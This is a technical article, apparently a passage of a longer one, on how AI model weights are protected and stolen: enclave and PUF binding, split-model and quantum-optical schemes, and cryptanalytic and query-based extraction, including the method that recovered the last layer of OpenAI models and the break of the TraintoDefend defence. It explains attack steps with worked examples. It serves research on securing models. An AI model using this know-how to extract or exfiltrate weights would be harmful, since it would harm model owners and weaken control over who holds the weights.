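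An enclave is weakest against the person who owns the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt that memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used these repetitions to work out secret signing keys. Anyone with a signing key can forge an attestation, even for a system that includes Nvidia's chips, and could trick a vendor into sending the decryption key to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD don't claim to stop physical attacks of this kind. Enclaves therefore suit a vendor who rents machines in a guarded data centre better than one who ships the model to customers they distrust.

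Unlike an obfuscated program, the software in an enclave can count queries and refuse to answer after, say, the thousandth. The count has to be kept where the customer can't reset it, for example on the vendor's server, because otherwise he could restore an earlier saved state and start again.

### Weights that work on one device

No two chips are exactly alike, even from the same production line. When SRAM, a common type of memory, powers on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors, and most cells settle the same way every time. The resulting pattern identifies the chip like a fingerprint, and a circuit that produces one is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. *RBNN* (2021), which applies the idea to compact neural networks for small connected devices, notes that most electronics already contain SRAM, so this kind of PUF needs no additional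 hardware.

The vendor can combine the fingerprint with a licence. In the simplest scheme that *RBNN* suggests, the key that unlocks the model is

model key = user key XOR device fingerprint

Suppose the model key is 0110 and the buyer's device has the fingerprint 1011. The vendor sends the buyer the user key 1101, and the device computes 1101 XOR 1011 = 0110. If the buyer gives the file and the user key to a friend whose device has the fingerprint 0010, the friend gets 1111, which does not unlock the model. The vendor can therefore charge for each device, and the device can compute the model key whenever it is needed. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) describes an earlier pay-per-device scheme, limited to one kind of image network, that used a PUF to scramble the trained model.

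Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024), in *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property in Neural Network Models*, consider a manufacturer whose competitor rebuilds a production machine part by part and copies its software. They link the network's weights to the original machine's PUF. The rebuilt machine has a different PUF, so it restores the wrong weights and the network is too inaccurate to use. They report achieving the intended loss of accuracy on several kinds of network.

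That result shows that the stored file is useless on any other machine. But the right machine has to restore the correct weights to run the model, and a thief who can read its memory at that moment can copy the weights to any computer. A PUF therefore works best with an enclave.

Fingerprints also have to be stable and hard to predict. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) cites research on how temperature changes affect SRAM fingerprints and on a mathematical attack against PUFs. The paper itself uses device fingerprints to trace when someone has trained one model on another's answers. Binding the weights to a device does not prevent that training, because the authorised device answers whatever its owner asks.

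### Models that nobody holds in full

Another approach is to spread a model over many machines so that none of them ever holds all of it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scheme for strangers who want to pool their computers to train and run a large model and share the income. Each participant holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to whoever holds the next stage. Customers receive only answers. The code and training data can be public, because the participants only need to prevent anyone from obtaining the full set of weights.

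Splitting the model isn't enough, because a participant can leave, rejoin under another name and collect the stages one after another. The scheme therefore keeps replacing the weights with different ones that compute the same function.

Suppose stage A ends by multiplying by 2 and stage B begins by multiplying by 3, so together they multiply by 6. The two participants agree on a random factor of 2. A multiplies its weight by this factor and B divides by it, so the weights become 4 and 1.5. The next time they change the weights, the factor is 5, and the weights become 20 and 0.3. A thief who kept A's original 2 and later obtained B's 0.3 gets 0.6 instead of 6. To repair the model, he needs the combined factor, 10. He has seen at most the latest factor, because honest participants delete each one after using it.

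In the actual scheme the factor is a random invertible matrix *T*. If *V* is the last table of weights in one stage and *U* the first in the next, each change replaces them as follows:

*V* → *VT*  and  *U* → *T*⁻¹*U*

The product *VU* stays the same. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, *T* has 2,048 rows and columns. Long and colleagues mostly use rotations, which don't magnify rounding errors. A rotation of that size has about two million independent numbers to guess. New participants must wait for two changes before they receive a stage, so that nobody can use a factor they saw to connect the old and new weights.

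Most language models also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. These tie a stage's weights to the changes on both of its sides, so a thief needs every stage within three consecutive changes. Let *p* be the share of all machines that he controls, *R* the number of copies of each stage and *S* the number of stages. His chance of success over *t* changes is about

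(*t* − 2)(3*pR*)^*S*

With *p* = 0.1%, ten copies and 20 stages, his chance of collecting all the stages over a million changes is less than 10⁻²⁴. Without the changes, he would almost certainly collect them all in that time. The protection is much weaker if he controls 1% of the machines and there are 100 copies of each stage. His chance under the same model is then about 37% in any three consecutive changes. Long and colleagues suggest keeping each machine in the stage it first received, which would make it harder for him to collect every stage.

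They tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. After 10,000 changes to the weights at standard precision, the models predicted text practically as well as before. Changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use.

A thief can also try to repair mismatched stages by further training. Long and colleagues stitched together Llama layers from different times, which produced models that started out about as bad as an untrained network. Training them to predict web text to a fixed standard took at least 60% of the computation needed to bring a new model to the same standard. This suggests that mismatched weights are little more useful than random ones. The researchers trained the new model themselves, so the result doesn't show that a thief would have to spend 60% of what Meta spent.

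Another attack takes less effort. If the same input passes through the model twice, a participant can compare the intermediate results and solve for the missing matrix. Long and colleagues consider it impractical for a thief to arrange identical inputs, and they think the network could easily prevent the attack. They ran their experiments as simulations on one machine, left out attacks that exploit timing or shared memory, and assumed that most participants are honest. If enough participants pooled their stages at the same moment, they would have the whole model.

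### Weights sent as laser light

The fourth device lets the customer do the computation himself, on data that never leaves his building, with weights he can't read properly. Sulimany, Vadlamani and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum-secure multiparty deep learning*, propose that the server send the weights again for every query, as very weak pulses of laser light. For each neuron in a layer, the procedure is:

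1. The server writes the neuron's weights into the strength and phase of a series of pulses. It chooses the average number of photons per weight, *μ*.
2. The client, who is the customer here, passes the pulses through optical components set according to his input. They mix the pulses so that the weighted sum the neuron needs ends up in a single pulse.
3. He amplifies that pulse by a factor *G*, sends a share of 1 − 1/*G* to a detector and puts the rest back.
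4. He reverses the mixing and returns all the pulses to the server.
5. The server measures how much noise the pulses have gained, and calculates the most the client could have learned about the weights.

The client applies ReLU to the sums on an ordinary computer and uses the results as his input for the next layer.

If a neuron has the weights 2 and 1 and a client's input is 3 and 4, the sum he needs is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. He scales his input from length 5 to length 1, which gives 0.6 and 0.8. The mixing produces one pulse that carries 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and another that carries 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1. He measures the first and multiplies by 5 to get 10. If he measured the second as well, he could solve for both weights.

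In a digital network he could do this without anyone noticing. But nobody can perfectly copy an unknown state of light, and measuring a weak pulse disturbs it. Even an honest client adds some noise. If *x̂*ᵢ is the *i*-th number of the scaled input, the *i*-th pulse returns with extra noise of

*η*ᵢ = (2 − 2/*G*) *x̂*ᵢ²

in units of the noise that laser light always has. With *G* = 3, the two pulses in the example gain 0.48 and 0.85 units. The squares of the scaled inputs add up to 1, so the total is 4/3 however many pulses there are. A wider layer spreads the same disturbance over more pulses, and Sulimany and colleagues calculate that the leakage per weight shrinks accordingly.

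The server uses the noise to calculate a limit on the leakage with Holevo's theorem, which caps how much information anyone can extract from a quantum state. The client's data can also leak because, by the formula for *η*ᵢ, a pulse comes back noisier where his input was larger. He can reduce this leak by lowering *G*, but then he reads the sum less accurately. If the server dims the light to protect the weights, the client needs a higher *G* for the same accuracy, which reveals more of his data.

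Sulimany and colleagues tested the scheme on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained an ordinary network with 784 inputs, 784 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which was right 98% of the time, and moved its weights into a computer simulation of the optical system. With fewer than four photons per weight and *G* = 3, the simulated system was right more than 96% of the time. It leaked less than 0.1 bits per weight to the client and less than 0.01 bits per input number to the server. Sulimany and colleagues compare the leak to the client with the precision a network needs to work well, typically 8 bits per weight and as little as 1 bit with the best compression methods.

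### How far the leakage bounds reach

The margin disappears over longer distances. The server can't tell whether missing light was lost in the fibre or kept by the client, so it has to assume the client kept it all. Sulimany and colleagues give losses of up to 6 decibels, or about three quarters of the light, as the range for networks within a building or a city. At those losses, the bound rises to as much as 4 bits per weight. This is an upper limit on what a client could learn, but it exceeds the 1 bit per weight that can be enough for a compressed network.

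The figures also cover only one transmission. The simulated network has about 620,000 weights, so a leak of 0.1 bits per weight comes to 62,000 bits. If the leaks added up, ten queries could reveal a full bit per weight. To prevent this, the server can reorder and rescale the neurons in each layer before every transmission, which leaves the answers unchanged. Sulimany and colleagues explain why this should limit the accumulation but don't calculate how much would still leak over thousands of queries. Even an honest client sees the result of every neuron, not just the final answer that an ordinary server returns.

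The original proof assumes that a cheating client handles and measures each pulse separately. A newer version, *Quantum-Secure Private Inference from Vacuum Fluctuations*, extends the bound on weight leakage to any attack that treats each pulse independently and in the same way. It reports more than 95% accuracy on MNIST. Neither version's bound covers a client who performs one joint operation on many pulses.

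A client who keeps too much light already has the information by the time the server notices. Sulimany and Trajtenberg-Mills (2026), in *Quantum-Secured AI*, acknowledge that the check mainly detects theft after it has happened. The server can then refuse to serve that client again, and if it inspects the light from each layer before sending the next, the client gets no further than one layer.

### From simulation to a working system

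Sludds, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues had already built a related system. In *Delocalized Photonic Deep Learning on the Internet's Edge* (2022), they sent weights as light through 86 kilometres of fibre in the Boston area, and the receiver classified handwritten digits with 98.8% accuracy. Their goal was to save energy on small devices, but they also claimed a security benefit. In a separate experiment they used less than one photon per multiplication, and they argued that with so little light, neither an eavesdropper nor the client can read individual weights.

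Sulimany and colleagues, whose team includes some of the same researchers, say that earlier system reveals the weights to the client. Repetition helps reconcile the two views. One weak pulse reveals little about a weight, but the earlier system broadcasts the same weights periodically, and a client who records many broadcasts can average out the noise. The server can't detect this recording because the client returns no light.

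The protocol with returned light still lacks a complete demonstration. In February 2026 Sulimany and Trajtenberg-Mills named a laboratory prototype as a next step. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a plan to demonstrate the method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and test it with healthcare devices, but gives no results. The journal *Physical Review X* has published the theory, according to Sulimany's *Quantum-Secure Deep Learning published in Physical Review X* (2025). Eleni Diamanti, a physicist outside the project, told MIT News in *New security protocol shields data from attackers during cloud-based computation* that she was looking forward to seeing how the protocol performs with experimental imperfections.

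All the parts exist in ordinary telecommunications equipment, but they are hard to combine at a useful size. Loss of light currently limits the client's mixing stage to a few dozen pulses, while the simulated network has 784 inputs. A large language model would need layers many times wider, and the server would have to send billions of weights for every token.

Quantum networks that already run may protect training data rather than the model. *Experimentally validated quantum-secure federated learning over a multi-user quantum network* (2025) describes an experiment that hides the data of participants who train a model together, but it explicitly does not address protecting the model.

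The optical method also differs from quantum copy protection because the client keeps no program. After sending the light back, the client has one answer and needs the server again for the next. The owner can therefore charge for each query and stop the service at any time, as with any hosted model. But the owner can't see the queries, so he can't spot imitators by their unusual questions and can only count how many each client sends.

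### Imitating a model that runs on a quantum computer

Some companies let customers query neural networks that run on quantum computers. The input sets the state of a few qubits, and a series of operations then rotates the qubits by angles that are the network's trained weights. The customer receives the measured probabilities rather than the quantum state. These are ordinary numbers that he can copy and use to train another model.

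Fu and Chen (2024), in *Quantum Neural Network Extraction Attack via Split Co-Teaching*, imitated quantum neural networks from their answers. Fu, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CopyQNN*, did so with fewer queries. They trained four-qubit networks to tell two kinds of image apart, such as the digits 6 and 7 or coats and sandals, and ran them on IBM_Brisbane, a 127-qubit quantum computer. For each task, the imitator sent 40 images five times over 24 hours, a total of 200 queries, compared with 18,000 in an earlier attack.

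The main obstacle was noise, because the machine's error rates change during the day and some answers are wrong. Fu and colleagues found that wrong answers were more common for images whose probabilities hardly changed between the five rounds, so they discarded the 40% of images whose probabilities varied least. This raised the share of correct labels from 87% to 96% in one task, and from 63% to 70% in the hardest of the four they report. The imitator then trained a small quantum classifier on the remaining images, on top of a component he had already trained on unlabelled images from a related task.

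The imitations were right on 64% to 99% of test images, depending on the task, and averaged 79%. Guessing would give 50%. The earlier attack averaged 70% under the same conditions, and a simple imitator that used all the answers without cleaning them reached 74%.

These numbers measure accuracy on the task, not agreement with the original, and part of the success may come from the images the imitator already had. The targets were also so small that an ordinary computer can easily simulate them, since sixteen numbers describe the state of four qubits. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how hard a large quantum model would be to imitate. But the only feature of the quantum computer that hindered the imitators was its noise, which also makes the answers worse for paying customers.

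## Recovering a model's parameters from its answers

An imitator usually settles for a program that answers as the original does, but some models' answers let him calculate the weights themselves. The simplest commercial example is logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* of a "yes", such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each of *d* input numbers by a weight, adds a bias *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

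*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Here *w*·*x* is the sum of the products of weights and inputs. Solving for that sum gives

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them, provided that no equation follows from the others.

Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return about 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378, and the formula turns the unrounded values into 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first number is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights. A customer who sees only three decimal places gets weights of 2.00 and −0.996 and a bias of 0.498, so rounding hardly protects this model.

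### Models on sale in 2016

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues tried to recover models' parameters from the answers of commercial prediction services. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise probabilities. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

In local tests, recovering the parameters of yes-or-no models took 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model takes, not on how much data the owner used to train it, so stealing a model can be cheap even if training it was expensive.

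An attack on Amazon's service recovered a model that recognised handwritten digits. The model had 64 inputs and ten possible answers, so 10 × 65 = 650 parameters. The attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and it cost seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every test input.

BigML sold decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions about the input. These have no equation to solve, but the exact probability often showed which end point an input had reached. The attackers changed one feature of the input at a time to find the values at which the path changed. They recovered a credit-scoring tree with 26 end points in 1,150 queries.

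They also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. Its equations have no direct solution, so they trained a second network to fit its answers. The copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs after one query per parameter, and on 99.96% after five per parameter.

If the model returned only the label, the customer in the example above would learn only whether 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5 is positive, but he could still look for the places where the label changes. If he keeps *x*₂ at 0, it changes at *x*₁ = −0.25, and if he keeps *x*₁ at 0, it changes at *x*₂ = 0.5. He can find each point by binary search, repeatedly testing the midpoint of a range and keeping the half that contains the change. Ten queries narrow the range about a thousandfold.

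The two points show that the weights are 4 times and −2 times the bias. They don't determine the scale, because a model with weights 4 and −2 and bias 1 gives the same labels as the original. A thief who wants only the labels doesn't need the scale.

Searches of this kind, which use a method by Lowd and Meek, took about 2,050 queries per model, fifty times as many as solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues needed fewer queries when they repeatedly retrained a copy on inputs near the copy's own boundary between the labels. After 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on more than 99% of test inputs. Hiding the probabilities increased the number of queries needed to steal a model, but the number was still small for models of this size.

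### What happens where a neuron switches on

A ReLU network's answer is piecewise linear in its input. Its slope stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, then changes by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

Suppose that, in some region, a network computes

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 3 ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5)

The attacker wants the neuron in the last term. The part *x*₁ + *x*₂ comes from other neurons, which stay on throughout. He can proceed as follows:

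1. He sets *x*₂ to 0 and varies *x*₁. Near −1 the answers lie on the line *x*₁, and near 1 they lie on the line 7*x*₁ + 1.5. The lines meet at *x*₁ = −0.25, where the neuron switches.
2. He measures the slopes on either side of this point. On one side they are 1 for both inputs, and on the other they are 7 for *x*₁ and −2 for *x*₂.
3. He subtracts. The other neurons cancel out, which leaves 6 and −3.
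4. Since the neuron's total is zero where it switches, 6 × (−0.25) + *b* = 0, so *b* = 1.5.

The recovered neuron, ReLU(6*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1.5), contributes exactly as much as the original, although it splits the weights differently.

The slopes don't show on which side of its switching point a neuron is active. Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias leaves the switching points and the size of the slope change the same. The two versions differ only by a linear term, because ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*. Early attacks tried every combination of signs in a layer, which means 65,536 combinations for 16 neurons and would mean about 10⁷⁷ for 256.

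Once the attacker has the first layer, he can calculate its outputs, treat them as the inputs of a smaller network, and repeat the procedure. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) developed this into an attack by treating the network like a cipher, with the weights in place of the secret key. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack recovered a network with about 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, using roughly three million queries. The attack worked only on networks with at most about three hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the final layer.

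### Which depths are learnable

Such attacks provably work on shallow networks. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives the first polynomial-time method for approximating every network with one hidden layer, when the copy is tested on normally distributed inputs. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size and the required accuracy.

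Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, recover networks exactly instead of approximately. For one hidden layer with *n* neurons and *d* inputs, they need a number of queries proportional to

*nd* + *n* log(1/*δ*)

The quantity *δ* measures how far the network is from unlucky coincidences, such as two neurons that switch at almost the same point. The first term is the number of weights in the hidden layer. The method fails only for a set of networks that random weights would produce with probability zero.

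Daniely and Granot also handle many networks with two hidden layers. The first hidden layer must have no more neurons than the network has inputs, and a change in any of its outputs must always affect the answer. Most networks meet the latter condition if the second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that, above a certain fixed depth, no polynomial-time learner can approximate every ReLU network, even if it chooses its queries and sees exact outputs. The proof assumes the security of either of two standard problems in cryptography, one of which is learning with errors (LWE). The result holds because networks of that depth can compute pseudorandom functions, which such a learner cannot learn.

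Chen and colleagues show, under a related assumption, that a learner given only random examples cannot efficiently learn networks with two hidden layers. This doesn't contradict Daniely and Granot's result, which lets the learner choose the inputs and excludes awkward networks. Nobody knows exactly how deep a network must be before choosing the inputs stops helping. Chen and colleagues link that question to an old open problem about the shallowest circuits that can compute a pseudorandom function.

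The difficulty of recovering a model also depends on how accurate the copy must be. According to *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022), a learner can achieve a small average error with a manageable number of examples, but needs far too many to achieve a small error on every input. A few ReLU neurons can produce a narrow spike in an otherwise flat function, and a learner can miss that spike just as he can miss a secret input. Daniely and Granot, who search along a line, avoid this problem by assuming that no two pieces of the function on that line follow the same formula, which rules out such a spike because the flat stretches on either side of it share a formula.

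### The deepest networks recovered so far

For several years, practical attacks reached only about the third hidden layer. Some reports described deeper recoveries, including one of a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons (about 1.2 million parameters), but Liu and colleagues point out that the experiments in that report recovered only the signs of the weights and took their absolute values as given.

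Liu and colleagues carried out the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, which classified MNIST digits or small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The attacker saw the raw outputs. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered trained networks from labels alone in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*.

| Hidden layers | Trained on | Answers used | Queries | Result | Source |
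|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 neurons | MNIST | Raw outputs | 300 million | Relative error of at most 0.036% on about 73% of inputs | Liu and colleagues |
| 8 of 8 neurons | CIFAR-10 | Raw outputs | 930 million | Same | Liu and colleagues |
| 4 of 16 neurons | MNIST | Labels | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5% of inputs | Ito and colleagues |
| 6 of 16 neurons | MNIST | Labels | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9% of inputs | Ito and colleagues |

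The first attack took less than two hours on a desktop processor and recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect an answer. The copy still failed on about a quarter of the inputs because of the missing 0.3%, so recovering a high share of the weights does not guarantee a good copy.

The attacker can't recover some weights, however many queries he makes. He measures a neuron's weights at the inputs where that neuron switches between off and on. If a neuron in the previous layer is off at all of those inputs, it outputs zero, so the weight connecting the two has no effect there. The weight still matters at any other inputs where both neurons are on.

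*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) compared ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks them instead. In the deepest hidden layer of the largest network, the attack recovered between 51 and 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. A plausible reason is that a leaky neuron still gives a nonzero output when its input is negative. The attacker had access to the network's internal values, so this wasn't an attack from answers alone.

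Errors also build up from layer to layer. When Liu and colleagues doubled the width to 16 neurons, the full attack could not get past the seventh hidden layer, where it found only 12 of the 16 neurons and recovered those imprecisely.

With labels alone, the attacker can't measure slopes. Instead he uses the surface in input space where the label changes, for example from 3 to 8. This surface is made of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. He follows it to a bend, then uses many binary searches to measure its direction on each side. By Ito and colleagues' figures, each bend took about 265,000 queries. They collected 20,000 bends for each network with four hidden layers and 400,000 for each with six.

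Their main advance was to find the signs without further queries. A neuron's weights influence the direction of the surface only on the side of a bend where the neuron is on. Comparing the directions on the two sides of about 50 bends usually shows which side that is. In a separate test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, where everything except the signs was already known, this method got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the earlier method.

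Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise, not pictures of digits, so the percentages in the table don't show how often the copies would agree on the images the networks were built for. The weights are stronger evidence that the copies match the originals. The attack recovered every neuron that was on for more than 1% of the test inputs, and after rescaling, each of those neurons' lists of hidden-layer weights was off by at most about 0.00001.

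The attack's obvious weakness is its cost. Recovering a network with six hidden layers of 16 neurons, or about 14,000 parameters, takes 106 billion queries. At Amazon's 2016 price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, those queries would cost about 10.6 million dollars, far more than training such a network would.

These attacks also assume that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers, can send any numbers as input, even ones no image would contain, and gets answers calculated with very high precision. Two papers from 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, address the first assumption.

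### One layer of a commercial language model

A different method has recovered part of much larger models. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of numbers into one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The list is far shorter than the vocabulary, and this difference is detectable in the model's answers.

Suppose the internal list holds a single number *h* and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose weights are 2, −1 and 3. If *h* is 2, the logits are (4, −2, 6), and if *h* is 0.5, they are (1, −0.5, 1.5). Every answer is a multiple of (2, −1, 3). An attacker who notices this learns that the internal list has only one entry and learns the last layer's weights up to a common factor.

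If the model uses 1,024 internal numbers, an attacker needs slightly more than 1,024 sets of logits. From these he can work out how many internal numbers there are and recover the table of weights, up to multiplication by an unknown 1,024-by-1,024 matrix.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on OpenAI's models. They recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, which confirmed that ada's internal list has 1,024 entries and babbage's has 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, they determined the length of the list and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

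The services didn't return full sets of logits, but a customer could see the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and raise the score of any token. An attacker could therefore raise a few tokens at a time until they appeared in the results, then calculate their original scores. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make this harder.

Because ada has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, its last layer has some 51 million weights, about 2,000 times as many as the largest network in the table above. The attack could handle so many because the last layer only multiplies and adds. The layers below it also contain non-linear steps, and an attacker sees their outputs only after the last layer has mixed them.

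### Training neurons to be alike

In 2025 Kurian and Aysu proposed TraintoDefend, a way of training networks so that attacks on the switching points fail. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, describe it and then defeat it. The defence adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

*L* = *L*(task) + *λ* Σ ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ⱼ‖²

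*L*(task) measures errors on the examples. *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ are the weights of two neurons in the same layer, and the sum covers the pairs the owner has selected. A larger *λ* pushes the weights in each pair closer together. The idea was that similar neurons would switch at the same time, so an attacker would measure a mixture of their weights and be unable to separate them. Since the attack must recover the first layer before deeper ones, the owner can protect that layer alone. Customers' queries take no longer to answer.

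In Kurian and Aysu's tests, the existing attacks failed to recover the protected networks within 48 hours. Wu and colleagues investigated why and found that the neurons hardly ever switched together. They made about 1.6 million small steps across switching points in six protected networks. With steps of about 0.00003, none crossed the switching points of two first-layer neurons at once.

The attack had failed at a later stage, where the attacker must sort the many switching points he has found by neuron before he can combine his measurements. The original program assigned two measurements to the same neuron if enough of their weights agreed, and for images with 784 pixels, ten matching weights were enough. With a threshold of three out of four, for example, it would treat the weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9) as the same neuron. Similar neurons often agreed on ten weights, so the program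 merged them into one group.

Wu and colleagues changed the sorting rule. They rescale one measurement to fit the other as closely as possible, measure the mismatch over all the weights, and then check whether the biases fit at the same scale. In the four-weight example, the best fit still leaves a mismatch of 35%, so the new rule treats the two neurons as distinct.

With this change, the attack recovered the weights of every first-layer neuron in all six networks, up to scale and sign, where it had previously recovered none. The largest relative error was about two in ten million. Kurian and Aysu had released the networks, which had between 8 and 64 neurons per hidden layer and classified MNIST digits. Wu and colleagues didn't recover complete networks, but they overcame the defence in the first layer. The original tests had shown only that one program couldn't sort its measurements.

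### Why whole language models remain out of reach

Nobody has publicly shown how to recover all the weights of a large language model from its answers. One obstacle is numerical precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that attacks on ReLU networks typically rely on 64-bit numbers and target small, simple networks, so it rules them out for the models it targets, which are larger image models that calculate with 16-bit numbers.

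Language models also commonly use 16 bits or fewer. Near 1, numbers in a common 16-bit format are about 0.001 apart, while 64-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. Rounding to that 16-bit format would erase the steps of 0.00003 that Wu and colleagues used to separate neurons.

An attacker who types text can replace one token with another, but he can't move a fraction of the way between them, so he has no direct way to approach a switching point. Many language models also have no sharp switching points, because they use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Researchers have begun to extend the attacks to other activation functions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), for example, covers a version of ReLU whose slope for negative numbers is a trained parameter, but that function still has a sharp bend.

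The number of queries is a further obstacle. Liu and colleagues' attack used about 44,000 queries for each of the roughly 6,800 parameters in their MNIST network. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters would take more than four quadrillion queries, or about 140,000 years at a thousand per second. The shallow network from 2020 needed only about 30 queries per parameter. That rate would cut the time to roughly a century, but language models are deep networks.

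These are extrapolations from current methods, and a better method could need far fewer queries. The hardness theorems don't rule out such a method, because they may not cover trained language models.

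## Training an imitator on a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The same procedure works on a competitor's model, as long as that model answers the developer's questions.

### How distillation works

1. The developer chooses prompts that call on the skills it wants, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
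2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, perhaps throwing out those that are wrong or badly written.
3. It takes a language model that it already has and adjusts the weights so that, after each prompt, the teacher's answer becomes more probable.

In the third step, the student is trained to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. Suppose the teacher answered "What is 12 × 15?" with "120 + 60 = 180". The student is given the question and "120 + 60 =", and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes its weights slightly so that "180" gets a higher probability. After thousands of examples, the student also writes out the steps for questions it has never seen.

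Let *q*ₜ(*v*) be the teacher's probability for token *v* at position *t* of an answer, and *p*ₜ(*v*) the student's. A developer who can see all of the teacher's probabilities minimises

*L*(full) = −Σₜ Σᵥ *q*ₜ(*v*) ln *p*ₜ(*v*)

The inner sum covers the whole vocabulary, and the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation in roughly this form in 2015. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, points out that outsiders can't do this with commercial models, because the services don't reveal enough of the probabilities. An outsider gets only the text, a series of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on that the teacher drew at random from its probabilities. The loss then becomes

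*L*(text) = −Σₜ ln *p*ₜ(*y*ₜ)

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) use this loss and let the developer give more weight to the answers that help the student most.

Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.70, "fox" 0.25 and "dog" 0.05, while the student gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Training with the first loss moves all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With the second loss, the developer sees only one token from the teacher, say "cat". Training then raises the student's probability of "cat" and lowers the other two, but the developer can't tell from that token that the teacher gave "fox" five times the probability of "dog".

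Over many draws from the same prompt, the average of the second loss equals the first, so the developer can recover the missing information with enough draws. It would need about 1,900 to estimate the probability of "fox" with a standard error of one percentage point. Long answers soon diverge, so the developer rarely sees the same opening twice, and the student has to generalise from similar passages. Most buyers of an imitator wouldn't notice the difference, because they want good answers rather than the teacher's exact word probabilities.

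### What the student already knows

Neither loss uses the teacher's weights, so the imitator can have any weights that make the teacher's answers probable, even in a network with a different number of layers. This lets the developer avoid the obstacles that stop anyone from recovering a language model's exact parameters, such as rounded numbers and the lack of sharp switching points. But there is no guarantee that the imitator will match the teacher on inputs unlike those the developer tried.

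The student's developer has usually also pretrained it on a vast amount of text, so it can write grammatical sentences and state many facts before training on the teacher's answers begins. In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the total error depends on how many bits it takes to single out the right program. Pretraining is like supplying most of those bits in advance. This is only an analogy, because nobody can calculate the number of bits for a real network, but it helps explain why a distillation set can be so small.

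*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. That was too little data to teach the model arithmetic or English, but it could teach the model how to lay out a solution using knowledge it already had.

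### The imitators of 2023

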